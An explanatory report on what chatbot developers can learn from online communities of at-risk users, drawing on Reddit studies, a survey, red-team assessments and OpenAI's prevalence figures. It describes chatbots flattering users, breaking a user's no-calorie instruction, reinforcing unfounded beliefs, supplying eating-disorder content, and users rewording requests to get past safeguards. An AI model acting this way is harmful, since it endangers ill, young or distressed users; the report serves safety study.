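# Learning about chatbot safety from online communities of at-risk users

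## At-risk users, their online communities and chatbot safety testing

Some people who use general-purpose chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT are ill, very young or in crisis. Many of them belong to online communities, such as Reddit discussion boards, private groups and chat servers, where they compare how chatbots behave, complain about failures and share ways around a chatbot's limits. A post that describes any of this is a community report. Developers test their chatbots before release and keep records of how people use them afterwards. It is an open question whether developers can learn from community reports about dangers that those methods miss, and on what terms they may use the reports.

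An invented post, of the kind a member of an eating-disorder recovery forum might write:

> I'm eight months into recovery. In spring I told the chatbot about my eating disorder and asked it never to give me calorie numbers, and it was good about that. Last night I asked for help planning dinners and it put a total next to every meal and said it was proud of my discipline. I reminded it. It apologised, and two messages later the numbers were back. I closed the app but I can't stop thinking about them. Is anyone else getting this since the update?

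A developer could learn several things from this. The chatbot followed an instruction for months, then stopped, and it broke the instruction again right after being corrected. Its praise for "discipline" looks like sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user when it should not. The writer suspects an update caused the change, so the developer could compare the versions before and after it. She also kept thinking about the numbers after she closed the app, which no record of the conversation would show.

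The post also omits the model version, the settings and the writer's exact words to the chatbot, and she may be wrong about the update. Checking these details is the job of trust and safety, the company function that finds, assesses and reduces harm to or by users of a product. If its staff can reproduce the failure and work out how far it extends, the post becomes safety intelligence, which is checked and interpreted information about real-world harm or misuse in a form the developer can act on. The most direct way to get the missing details would be for the writer to share the conversation herself. This would be data donation, a person's informed decision to give researchers their own records, such as chat logs.

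The developer's obligations to her would be harder to settle. She was writing to other forum members, not a company. At a minimum, the company's use of her post should not make her identifiable, and if the failure is real, she has a fair claim to see it fixed. Whether the developer should have asked her first depends on facts beyond the post, such as how public the forum is and what the company plans to do with her words.

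### Who counts as at risk

An at-risk user is a person whose health, age or circumstances make a chatbot failure more likely to cause serious harm. The same answer can therefore be harmless to most people and dangerous to a few. For example, most people who ask for a dinner plan would not mind calorie totals, but the totals could harm someone with an eating disorder. A tester with no history of an eating disorder might well mark a plan that includes them as helpful.

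Some experimental evidence suggests that chatbots also behave worse with such users. For *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), researchers simulated users with various mental-health vulnerabilities, had them talk to several chatbots with six different intents, and used an automated judge to score how concerning the chatbots' behaviour was. Scores were significantly lower (p < 0.001) when a simulated healthy adult talked to the chatbots with the same six intents. The researchers conclude that the risks are specific to vulnerable users. It seems safer to conclude only that the risks are greater for them, since lower scores don't rule out risks to healthy users, and a conversation with a distressed person offers more openings for a bad reply. Because simulated users cannot be harmed, the experiment also measures only how chatbots behave, not how their behaviour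 affects people.

Being at risk is different from having a diagnosis. Many people with bipolar disorder or a past eating disorder are stable, have good care and use a chatbot mostly for work. Someone with no diagnosis may be in danger for a few weeks after a bereavement, or after several nights without sleep, and then recover. Age is separate from both. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, the company automatically moves users into a teen version if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if its system estimates that they are under 18. The rule applies to healthy teenagers too, until they turn 18.

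A person's risk can also rise while the people around them mistake it for something milder. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman whose parents attributed her anxiety and poor sleep in the fall of 2024 to job hunting. By Thanksgiving she was using the word depression. She confided her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT but hid them from her therapist, her parents and her best friend, and she later died. A developer that permanently labeled certain accounts "at risk" based on a diagnosis or a sign-up form would have missed her, and would keep treating many recovered people as fragile.

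### Four kinds of community

People who share an illness or a symptom meet in online forums about it. *Like a Therapist, But Not* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about AI and mental health, grouped such forums by the categories of DSM-5, the American manual of psychiatric diagnoses, with one group for eating disorders and another for general mental health. Chatbots are a side topic in these forums. Of the 249,768 posts the study processed from r/mentalhealth, which has 552,000 subscribers, 179 were relevant to AI, or about one in 1,400.

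Product forums bring together users of one chatbot or companion app, or of chatbots generally. Almost every post concerns the technology, and members are well placed to compare one version with the next. They also discuss workarounds, meaning anything users do to change or avoid a chatbot's limits. People use workarounds to obtain harmful content, to keep support they value, or to protect themselves. The writer of the invented post used a protective workaround when she told the chatbot to leave out numbers.

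The members of recovery and family support groups are people trying to get better and the relatives, partners and friends of people who are unwell. Their reports are often second-hand, which helps in identifying delusions because a person with a delusion does not usually recognise it as one. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) used an online survey, not a forum, to collect 185 reports from both people who said that chatbot use had harmed their mental health and those close to someone affected. A husband can describe what his wife came to believe and how it harmed her, but he may never have read the chat.

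Some online groups encourage disordered eating, self-harm or suicide, and their members may post complaints that a chatbot refused them. Some of these groups also make their own chatbots. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, has a page called *Vulnerable chatbot users* that includes an entry from March 2025 on at least 10,000 chatbots that allegedly promote eating disorders, self-harm or the sexualisation of minors. The entry lists unidentified online communities among the parties that deployed them.

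These labels fit forums better than they fit members. The Reddit forum r/ChatbotAddiction is about a kind of product, but many who post there also use the forum to recover from it. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) analysed 2,428 posts from 2023 to 2025, drawn from r/ChatbotAddiction and r/AIDangers, a forum for people worried about AI in general. Replies to the invented post might come from a member who had the same trouble, a frightened parent, and someone in relapse who wants to know which chatbot will give the numbers most readily. A developer who judged all three by the forum's name would misread at least one.

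People in distress also post outside the forums one would expect. To find people who discuss AI alongside suicidal thoughts or severe distress, *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) therefore searched all of Reddit instead of starting from a list of communities. It began with a few phrases, added vocabulary from the posts it found, and searched again. The final terms ranged from "suicidal" and "psychosis" to "loneliness" and "AI companion".

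### What a developer already has

Developers also have sources of evidence other than forums. They use evaluations and red-teaming before release and post-market monitoring afterwards. Post-market monitoring, a term also used in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, is the systematic collection of evidence about a product in use. It can draw on usage logs, complaints, incident databases and community reports.

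An evaluation is a set of test conversations with a scoring rule, which a developer can run on every new model to compare results. It covers only the failures that somebody thought to test for. Until October 2025, OpenAI's standard set of safety tests had no section on emotional reliance or on psychosis and mania. OpenAI announced both additions in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that the error rates on the new tests do not describe ordinary use, because the company built the tests around cases its models were still handling badly. On more than 1,000 hard conversations about mental health, an automated grader scored the updated GPT-5 as meeting OpenAI's standard 92% of the time, against 27% for the previous version, so failures fell by almost 90%. In real traffic, OpenAI estimated that failures fell by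 65%, but it did not publish the starting rate. The standard itself is open to some dispute, since the clinicians who rated the answers agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time.

In red-teaming, people or programs deliberately try to make a model fail, usually before release. It can turn up failures that no fixed test contains, but the testers are playing a role, on accounts with little history. Both points came up in a dispute over ChatGPT's teen version in October 2026. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, testers from outside OpenAI tried more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. On more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, they wrote openly about suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating, and no alert reached the parent. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese news article that relays Reuters, OpenAI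 replied that alerts can take some hours to start working after the accounts are linked, and that most of the tests may have ended by then. Common Sense Media, the nonprofit that published the assessment, answered that some of the accounts had been linked for long enough and that none had produced a timely alert. Only accounts with weeks of sensitive conversation ever produced an alert. Even if OpenAI is right about the delay, a parent who links the accounts on the evening they become worried would face the same delay.

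Usage logs are the developer's own records of conversations and behaviour inside its product. They contain the exact words, the model version and the time, which a forum post almost never does. They do not record what happens offline, such as whether the user slept, ate or went to hospital afterwards. There is also far too much to read. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that has millions of ChatGPT messages to go through and cannot keep up. Software checks the rest, but it finds only what its designers set it to look for.

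Complaints reach the company directly, through a report button, an email or, in extreme cases, a lawsuit. They often concern a particular conversation that staff can look up. But the user has to recognise that something went wrong and have the energy to write, and a person whose delusion a chatbot has just confirmed sees nothing to complain about. Lawsuits reveal much more detail but come late. In February 2026 a court had just brought together a number of mental-health cases about ChatGPT in a single California proceeding, as OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) notes.

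Incident databases are public collections of reported harms that allow comparison between companies. Their entries rest largely on press coverage and court filings, so a harm that no journalist or lawyer took up is unlikely to appear. The woman in NPR's account has an entry in the AI Incident Database because her mother wrote an essay about her for The New York Times. Another entry, on mental-health crises among ChatGPT users, relies partly on OpenAI's own published estimates, so treating it as independent confirmation of those estimates would count them twice.

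Unlike these sources, a community report can describe what the failure meant to the person, what happened next, and whether others have noticed the same thing. But it is unverified and exists only if someone chose to write it, so no forum would have revealed the danger facing a woman who confided only in a chatbot.

### How many people are involved

The best-known figures on scale come from OpenAI, which published them on October 27, 2025. The last column of the table is an estimate, calculated by multiplying the 2025 rates by a user base of 1.2 billion on the assumption that those rates still hold.

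| Signs in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users per week, if the rate still holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (this share also counts implicit signs and suicidal thoughts) | 1.8 million |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 840,000 |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.8 million |

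To make the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what each kind of conversation looks like, had outside clinicians review its definitions, and measured how often such conversations occurred in real traffic. It called the results an initial analysis that might change materially. The announcement gives no sample size or error range. Some users appear in more than one row, so the rows can't be added to get a total. The figures are based on signs in a week's conversations, so they estimate how many people seemed to be in trouble that week, not how many have an illness.

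Rare events are hard to count, in forum searches as well as chatbot conversations, because even a low error rate can produce more false alarms than correct flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are relevant, and recall is the share of relevant items that get flagged. Suppose 1,500 of a million users (0.15%) are in danger, and a detector catches 90% of them but also flags 1% of everyone else (both detector rates are invented). It flags 1,350 people correctly and 9,985 by mistake, so recall is 90% and precision is about 12%. A company that simply counted the flags would report more than seven times the true number of users in danger. A stricter detector would raise fewer false alarms but miss more people. OpenAI acknowledges this trade-off and says it tolerates some false positives to get useful recall, but it does not explain whether or how it corrected its published percentages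 for them.

The user count has grown since then. OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), from September, mentions "our collective 1.2B weekly users", which might include other products, but on December 3 DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese news brief relaying Bloomberg, reported more than 1.2 billion for ChatGPT itself. The rates may also have changed, because people who joined in 2026 may differ from earlier users, and OpenAI has since changed both its models and its product for teenagers.

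Even if the true rates were a tenth of OpenAI's estimates, around 180,000 people would show signs of suicidal planning or intent in a single week, while the whole r/mentalhealth collection contains 179 posts about AI. Nobody can work out from forum posts how common a failure is. A developer would read them for details like those in the invented post, where a safeguard that had worked since spring failed over a dinner plan.

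## What at-risk users post about chatbots, and who is missing

Community reports fall roughly into four kinds: failures, benefits, dependence and workarounds. One post can belong to several. For example, someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) might write that a chatbot calms her every night by agreeing that she has locked the door, and that she can no longer sleep without asking it. She is describing both a benefit and dependence, and a clinician would probably see a failure too, because repeated reassurance tends to keep this kind of anxiety going.

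Three studies from 2026 show the range of what people post. All three used Reddit, whose public posts researchers can collect in bulk.

| Study | Communities and period | Posts collected | Posts kept | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Like a Therapist, But Not* | 47 mental-health forums, November 2022 to August 2025 | 4,703,056 | 5,126 | Language models, after a comparison with 100 posts that people had labelled |
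| *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* | r/AIDangers and r/ChatbotAddiction, 2023 to 2025 | 2,428 | No relevance filter described | Language models |
| *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* | 33 forums about mental health, support or AI, January 2023 to January 2026 | 3,342,335 | 2,008 | People, who read 230 posts |

In the two large studies, researchers kept about one post in 920 and one in 1,660. When a filter discards that much, its design has a large effect on what the researchers find.

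### Benefits and failures

For *Like a Therapist, But Not*, the researchers selected 572,734 posts containing any of 146 AI-related keywords, then used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to screen all of them. Only 6,206 posts, about 1%, concerned the use of AI for therapy or emotional support. Removing advertisements and irrelevant posts left 5,126. People described their own use in 3,605 of these and asked for advice or other people's experiences in the other 1,521.

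Two larger models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, labelled each post for usefulness, risk, sentiment and other qualities. The researchers gave each model the labels it had handled best on the 100 test posts. Gemini 3 Pro's F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.84 for identifying whether a post mentions a risk. Its score was lower on subtler questions, such as whether the chatbot shared the user's goals (0.64).

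The models labelled 59% of the posts as calling AI useful and 51% as mentioning a risk or limitation, so at least 10% got both labels. The second label covers suicidal thoughts, but also subscription prices and the environmental impact of AI, so the 51% does not measure harm. Dependence was the most common concern, ahead of worsening symptoms, wrong information and privacy.

The problems people described depended on why they used the chatbot. Those who used it to check symptoms worried most about wrong information, while those who used it for company worried most about dependence. People who sought reassurance described loops in which each answer led to another question. These loops are hard to catch in tests that score one reply at a time, because each reply may be kind and accurate.

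The researchers also compared the labels with how positive each post was about AI. Help with a task the user cared about was strongly associated with positive sentiment (Cramér's V of 0.93, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one), while emotional closeness to the chatbot was only weakly associated with it (0.12). The first result is partly circular, because a person who reports being helped will nearly always sound positive. The second is more surprising, and it suggests that developers can't take a user's affection for a chatbot as a sign that it is doing the user good.

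### Dependence and attempts to quit

UBC Engineering's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?*, a summary of research on 334 Reddit posts, describes three patterns among people who called themselves addicted or feared that they were. Some were absorbed in role play and fantasy worlds, some treated the chatbot as a close friend or partner, and some could not stop asking it questions. AI addiction is not a clinical diagnosis, but the posters described feeling anxious when they tried to quit and said their work or studies had suffered. A safeguard designed for companion characters would do little for the third group, who may be using an ordinary assistant.

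In *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, language models assigned each post one of 14 themes, which the researchers grouped into five broader ones. The largest group, about people's struggles to control their use, contains 457 posts. The paper reports this as 38.57% of all posts, but it is about 19% of the 2,428 posts. The 38.57% is a share of 1,185, the total of the theme counts, and the paper does not explain why that total is less than half of all posts. Either percentage also depends on how many posts came from each of the two forums, since many of the other posts are about human extinction or lost jobs.

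Within the group, 176 posts were about addiction and displaced relationships, and 225 were about relapse, recovery or coping. Much of what a developer could learn there therefore comes from people who are trying to stop and can say what makes it difficult. One of them had relied on a single AI companion for more than a year when an update made it colder. The user knew it wasn't human but still felt rejected, and left. A developer planning a similar change would want to know that some users may experience it as a bereavement.

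404 Media's *Inside ‘AI Addiction’ Support Groups* adds interviews with members of the recovery forums. Several had turned to a forum after a therapist failed to take them seriously, or because they knew of nowhere else to go. One 18-year-old deleted a companion app after a sleepover where he had wanted to leave his friends to talk to its characters. He later reinstalled it, used it for a few months and deleted it again. If he had posted only on the day he first quit, readers would probably have thought he had succeeded.

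### Three purposes of a workaround

People get around a chatbot's limits for different purposes. Someone might reword a question to get dangerous instructions, or to continue a conversation that a safeguard ended by mistake. The technique alone seldom reveals the purpose, but the rest of the post often does.

Some users want harmful content, such as encouragement to starve. When a chatbot provides it, the developer should repair the safeguard, check whether close variants of the request also get through, and limit who sees the details. The repaired chatbot also needs to do more than refuse, because the person asking may be very ill and a bare refusal may send them to a product with fewer limits.

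Other users want to restore support that a safeguard interrupted. Someone who mentions an old suicide attempt while talking about a bad week might receive a list of hotlines and then nothing else, so they rephrase or try another chatbot. The evidence for these workarounds is indirect. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* cites research in which generic referrals overlooked people's circumstances and interrupted their support. In its own survey, 81% of participants had received generic or repetitive replies at least occasionally. Neither finding measures how many people then tried a workaround. If a developer confirms such a case, the fix should address the false alarm or, if the alarm was correct, how the chatbot behaved afterward. Blocking the workaround without fixing the underlying problem would leave the user worse off.

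A third purpose is self-protection. Members of the recovery forums delete apps, block websites and report to one another in weekly check-in threads, according to 404 Media. The writer of the invented post was also protecting herself when she told her chatbot to leave out calorie numbers. Developers can support these efforts by offering such limits as settings that persist after updates. They can also avoid undermining users who are trying to quit. One member of a recovery forum complained of constant emails from the characters they were trying to leave.

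One person can have more than one purpose. A 40-year-old web developer told 404 Media that he used to spend his working hours getting around chatbots' limits, partly to write erotic stories. He later founded a recovery forum. A company that classified him only as a rule-breaker would have missed both his dependence and what he could have told it about the product.

### Groups that promote harm

The clearest public account of harm-promoting groups is *Character Flaws* (2025), by Graphika, a company that maps online networks. Its analysts searched for chatbot characters active on January 31, 2025, on five platforms where users create and share them. They also read public discussions on Reddit, 4chan, Discord, X and Tumblr. Groups that promote eating disorders and self-harm existed long before modern chatbots, and Graphika found that they adopted character-building tools early. Some members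 had considerable technical skill and taught the rest. On the character platforms, beginners could start chatting with a harmful character immediately.

Graphika also counted more than 10,000 chatbots that presented sexualised minors, but it gave no comparable total for eating disorders or self-harm. Nobody has published a count of chatbots that promote eating disorders, though a reader could easily mistake the AI Incident Database's figure for one, because its entry on at least 10,000 harmful chatbots lists all these categories together.

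According to Graphika, people in these groups often say they joined to feel less alone. The characters probably meet some of that need. Developers can therefore learn from these groups what users need, as well as where safeguards fail. When a developer removes a character, it may take away what a sick person regards as company, so that is a good time to offer something better.

Outside testers had already shown that chatbots could produce such material. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *AI and Eating Disorders* (2023) reported that AI tools gave harmful eating disorder content in response to 41% of test prompts, and that chatbots alone did so for 23%. That same year, users exposed dieting advice from Tessa, an eating disorder helpline's chatbot. The 2023 figures are out of date because developers have since replaced the models. In August 2025 the Center tested ChatGPT by posing as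 three 13-year-olds, each with 20 prepared prompts, and got harmful advice about half the time, according to Vilcarino's *Researchers Posed as a Teen in Crisis* (2025). The two results don't form a trend, because the testers used different prompts and covered different subjects. They also come from researchers posing as users, so they cannot show how often real users ask for such content.

### Checking forum posts against a survey

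*I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* is the only one of the three Reddit studies that took its findings to a separate group of people. To filter posts, the researchers used example sentences instead of keywords, some about using AI and others expressing severe distress or suicide risk. Software scored how closely each sentence in a post resembled the examples and kept the post if it passed a threshold on both subjects. The researchers set the thresholds by reading 20 borderline posts at a time and accepting a level at which at least half mentioned the subject. This method catches people who describe despair without using an expected word, but it also lets in false matches, so the 2,008 posts it kept are candidates rather than confirmed cases.

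A clinical psychology researcher and a computer scientist read 100 of these posts and noted the themes they found, without starting from a prepared list. After further rounds, the team had read 230 posts from 16 forums and had a codebook of eight broad categories and 27 narrower codes. The categories cover why people turned to AI, what happened in the conversation, how it affected them, and what they wished the chatbot had done.

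Three researchers then coded the same 100 posts separately. Their agreement was modest, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.56 for the broad categories and 0.48 for the narrow codes (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). They therefore treated the codebook as a way to organise ideas and turned it into survey questions.

The researchers recruited 202 adults in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. In the past year, all of them had used AI for emotional support and had also experienced suicidal thoughts, self-harm, emergency or inpatient care, or symptoms or treatment of a diagnosed mental-health condition. About half (104) reported suicidal ideation, meaning a wish to be dead or thoughts of killing themselves. Most (71%) were in therapy, on psychiatric medication, or both.

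#### What the survey supported

The survey strongly supported the pattern in the forums of people turning to chatbots to avoid the social consequences of telling someone. The most common reason was not wanting to burden or worry another person (62%), followed by fear of judgment or misunderstanding (53%). About 30% cited cost, and about 30% cited waiting times. Only 40% said they had no one they trusted to talk to, so many who feared being a burden did have someone.

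The situations and complaints about chatbot behaviour that users described on Reddit also appeared in the survey. More than half of the participants often used AI to get through intense distress, to make sense of a particular event, or as a regular outlet. About 74% had encountered sycophancy, which was more strongly associated with bad outcomes than any other behaviour. Generic replies were a close second, which suggests that developers should treat them as a safety problem as well as an annoyance.

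Shame and loss of control, which are prominent in the forum posts, matched participants' experience less well. The researchers showed participants eight short first-person accounts, four of them adapted from Reddit, and no account matched the experience of a majority. Participants typically recognised the circumstances but rejected the self-hatred or the feeling of being stuck. On a separate scale of reliance on AI, 22% scored at or above the midpoint. Three quarters said AI was often helpful, and 3% said it was often harmful or destabilising.

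The survey also found that 28% had thought their problem wasn't serious enough for professional help, a reason missing from the codebook. There may be other missing reasons. The survey's questions came from the codebook, so it was good at testing what the forums contained but poor at finding what they had left out.

#### How people with suicidal ideation differed

Participants with suicidal ideation reported the same benefits as other participants but more problems. The largest difference was in harmful chatbot behaviour (0.57 standard deviations), which covered encouraging or normalising something harmful, discouraging the person from talking to others, and reinforcing an unfounded belief. These participants also scored 0.33 to 0.47 standard deviations higher on reliance, destabilising experiences, attachment and self-judgment.

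Overall, 54% had encountered at least one of the three harmful behaviours. The share was 44% among people without active suicidal thoughts, 67% among those with them, and 90% among the 21 people who had spent time in a psychiatric hospital that year. These figures include anyone who answered "rarely", so one incident was enough. They also depend on memory, and people who had been in hospital may have gone back over old conversations more carefully.

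Heavier use does not seem to explain the pattern, since people who used AI more often did not report more harmful behaviour by chatbots. At-risk users may have had different conversations, or the chatbots may have responded worse to them in similar ones. The survey cannot separate these explanations, but the earlier audit makes the second more plausible, because chatbots behaved worse with simulated vulnerable users.

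People with suicidal ideation also identified more strongly with every account taken from Reddit. So the forum posts seem to describe people at higher risk better than they describe everyone who uses AI for support. This makes the posts more useful for finding dangerous failures and less useful for estimating how common those failures are.

#### Why preference for crisis escalation fell

Participants ranked six replies to a person who tells a chatbot they are thinking about suicide. Three replies gave crisis resources or connected the person to a human. The other three kept the conversation going, for example by asking what help the person wanted. The researchers subtracted the average rank of the crisis replies from the average rank of the conversational ones. Scores could range from −3, for someone who put all three crisis replies at the bottom, to +3 (5 − 2), for someone who put them all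 at the top.

The average score was +1.30 among people without suicidal ideation, +0.54 among those with it, and +0.07 among people with two or more signs of high risk. The people at greatest risk were therefore close to indifferent on average, not opposed to crisis help as a group. An average near zero can also reflect divided opinions. Across the whole survey, 22% of people made immediate connection to a human their first choice and 25% made it their last.

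The survey did not test why the preference fell, but other answers suggest possible reasons. One in five participants had used AI because they were afraid of what might happen if they told a professional. One of them was caring for a seriously ill spouse and had nobody to take over if hospitalized. People who turned to a chatbot to avoid burdening others, or to keep a conversation confidential, may also see a handoff as what they were trying to avoid. People who have been in crisis before probably already know the hotline numbers, and some will have had bad experiences with them. To test these explanations, researchers would have to ask people why they ranked the options as they did.

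Users' preferences are also a poor guide to what works. Participants whose chatbot had suggested professional help were no more likely to say they had contacted a professional. Those whose chatbot had suggested a friend, relative or peer had about twice the odds of saying they had contacted someone they trusted. This association may not be causal, since a chatbot may suggest friends mainly to people who have mentioned them. Developers could still try responses based on it, such as offering to help the user write a short message to a person they consider safe.

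### Who is missing

Most people who use a chatbot never post about it. Those who are content have little reason to, and those who quit may want to forget the experience. If many people confide in a chatbot because they don't want to burden anyone, as the survey suggests, some will hesitate to burden a forum too, although anonymity probably makes posting easier.

Some people also stay quiet because of how other forum users react to posts. When the 18-year-old in 404 Media's account was first trying to quit, he saw users criticise people who wrote about deleting their accounts. He read without posting and concluded that he might be the one misunderstanding things. A researcher who collected posts from that period would have found users defending the product and nothing from him.

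Some people are too ill to write, or do not recognise the harm. 404 Media describes a man who became convinced, through ChatGPT, that he had discovered a flaw in humanity's understanding of physics. A friend realised that something was wrong. If the man had posted then, he would probably have written about physics, and a filter for complaints about chatbots would have missed it. Relatives can fill part of the gap, but not for people who have nobody close to them. Futurism interviewed a woman who flew to her son while he was in a crisis with grandiose delusions, and who exchanged messages with the moderator of a support group on the worst nights.

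Only others can tell the stories of people who have died. WAER (2026), a radio station that carried an NPR report on the Human Line support group, relates that six of 10 early responses concerned a death or a hospitalisation. That proportion can't be generalised to all chatbot users, because people whose relative had a mild problem were unlikely to look for such a group. The group then outgrew its Reddit chat and moved to Discord, a platform of separate chat servers. Its moderators put researchers in touch with members who wanted to share their stories, but anyone searching only Reddit would now miss most of the group's discussions.

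Language is another limit. *Like a Therapist, But Not* covers only posts in English, and the survey was open only to fluent English speakers. Graphika's map of eating disorder and self-harm accounts on X includes clusters in several other languages. A safeguard that works in English may fail in Portuguese, and none of these studies would show that.

The survey also left out everyone under 18. Younger adults in the survey reported more harmful chatbot behaviour and worse outcomes than older adults, though they didn't use AI more often. Assuming that this trend stops at 18 would be risky.

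Data cleaning can exclude even people who do post. *Like a Therapist, But Not* left out all comments, deleted posts, and the shortest tenth of posts. These steps are sensible, but they also remove the person who adds "same here" under someone else's complaint and the one who confesses something at night and deletes it in the morning. Collecting more posts would not help, because the same cleaning would remove the same kinds of people, and those who never post would still be missing.

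### Why a share of posts is not a rate of harm

Even if half of the posts in a collection describe harm, chatbots may harm only a small share of their users. The table shows two invented populations of one million users each, in which nobody posts more than once.

| | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| Users harmed | 10,000 (1%) | 200,000 (20%) |
| Harmed users who post | 1 in 50 | 1 in 1,000 |
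| Other users who post | 1 in 4,950 | 1 in 4,000 |
| Posts describing harm | 200 | 200 |
| Other posts | 200 | 200 |

Populations A and B each produce 400 posts, half of them about harm, although harm is 20 times as common in B. The ratio of harm posts to other posts equals the ratio of harmed to unharmed users, multiplied by how much more likely a harmed user is to post. This is 1/99 × 99 in A and 1/4 × 4 in B, so both ratios are 1. A developer can't calculate the rate of harm from posts without knowing how much more likely harmed users are to post, and none of the three Reddit studies measured this.

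The distortion can be large in real forums. In *Like a Therapist, But Not*, the filter found 495 relevant posts among 215,176 from r/Anxiety, or one in 435. In r/SuicideWatch, a forum for people with suicidal thoughts, it found three among 337,310. This gap more likely reflects how rarely people writing in an emergency stop to discuss software than how rarely they use AI. If it reflected use, anxious people would be about 260 times as likely as suicidal people to turn to AI for support. The filter also matters, since *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* used a different one and did find posts from r/SuicideWatch to code.

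Post counts can also overstate the number of people posting, since one distressed user may write 20 times. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* deliberately kept no usernames, which protects the posters but makes it impossible to count them.

A survey avoids some of these problems by asking everyone in a sample the same questions, but the result still depends on what counts as harm. Of the same 202 people, 3% said their conversations were often harmful, but 54% had encountered at least one harmful behaviour. Neither figure applies to chatbot users in general, because the survey recruited only people with recent mental-health problems who had already used AI for support.

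Changes over time are somewhat easier to interpret. If complaints about calorie numbers in one forum triple in the week after an update, the update is the first thing to check, because people's posting habits rarely change that quickly unless a news story or a new forum rule prompts them. The developer still won't know how many users are affected.

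## Collecting and classifying posts at scale

A developer can't notice that complaints tripled after an update until someone has found them. In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) describe one method in unusual detail. They used a language model to search 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 and classify those that described harm from AI. Nearly all the researchers work at Google, and Rowe did the research there as a student.

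The team defined harm broadly, from suicidal crises to faulty code, and included people's fears as well as things that had happened to them. It was not looking for at-risk users in particular, and posts about them are a small part of the result and easy to lose during collection and classification.

### From all of Reddit to 575,000 posts

The researchers began by labelling 124 posts from 90 forums where they knew people discussed harm from AI. These included r/ChatbotAddiction, r/AIPsychosisRecovery, r/Anxiety and r/OCD, but no forum for eating disorders or suicidal thoughts. They used the posts to decide what counted as harm. For example, a hypothetical harm counted only if the writer was clearly distressed about it. They also used the posts to write a prompt for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, a small and cheap Google model.

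To choose the forums, they next ran the prompt on a sample of posts from all active forums in May and June 2026, leaving out posts of fewer than 50 words and forums with fewer than 60 posts remaining. They kept the 1,000 forums with the highest share of posts about AI harm, labelled another 310 posts from those forums, and revised the prompt to exclude generic complaints about account access. Finally, they ran the revised prompt on 18 months of posts from the 1,000 forums. It flagged about 575,000 posts, or one in ten.

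Ranking forums by their share of harm posts favours forums about AI products. *Like a Therapist, But Not* found that about one post in 1,400 on r/mentalhealth was relevant to AI, so a forum like that would probably not make a list where the average share is one in ten. Neither would an eating-disorder forum where chatbots come up as rarely, and the invented post about calorie numbers would then go unread, however good the filter was.

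An earlier Google study, *Understanding Help Seeking for Digital Privacy, Safety, and Security on Reddit* (Thomas, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), used a more generous rule. It sampled 100 posts from each of 117,390 forums and kept every accessible forum with at least one relevant post. Even under this rule, a forum where one post in 1,400 is relevant would have only about a 7% chance of being included, assuming the model made no mistakes. A developer who cares about at-risk users would do better to pick the illness forums by hand and accept that most posts there will be about something else.

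### How many relevant posts the filter missed

To check the filter, two researchers read 50 posts it had flagged and 50 it had not. They report a precision of 0.70 and a recall of 0.97, which imply that 35 of the flagged posts and one of the unflagged posts were relevant (35/36 = 0.97).

That recall applies only to the 100 posts in the sample. Flagged posts made up half of the sample but only a tenth of the whole collection, so each unflagged post in the sample represents about nine times as many posts as each flagged one.

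| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Posts in the sample | 50 | 50 |
| Relevant posts in the sample | 35 | 1 |
| Posts in the collection | 575,000 | 5,125,000 |
| Relevant posts in the collection, at the same rates | 402,500 | 102,500 |

At these rates, the filter found 402,500 of 505,000 relevant posts, a recall of about 80%. This assumes the filter ran on all 5.7 million posts, which the team's cost breakdown confirms by listing 5,754,505 filtering decisions. Precision remains 70% because it depends only on the flagged posts.

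The 80% recall estimate is very uncertain because it depends on a single missed post. The same calculation would give 100% if the researchers had found no misses and 66% if they had found two. They initially disagreed about 10 of the 100 posts, so one judgement could easily have been different.

The usual 95% confidence interval for the share of unflagged posts that were relevant runs from 0.05% to 10.6%. If the share were 10.6%, a random sample of 50 would contain one or no relevant posts about 2.5% of the time. If it were 0.05%, a sample would contain at least one about 2.5% of the time. The interval corresponds to anything from about 2,600 to 546,000 missed posts, so recall could lie anywhere between 42% and 99%, even if the 402,500 figure were exact.

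Lawyers who search large archives for evidence face the same problem. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) gives an example in which a search finds 1,000 relevant documents and misses 3,000 among the 100,000 it did not retrieve, so its true recall is 25%. Someone who checks 100 retrieved and 100 unretrieved documents will estimate recall at 31% on average. About one time in 20, they will find no missed documents and estimate it at 100%. Webber adds that people who evaluate their own search have an incentive to keep the sample small, because a larger one is more likely to include a missed document.

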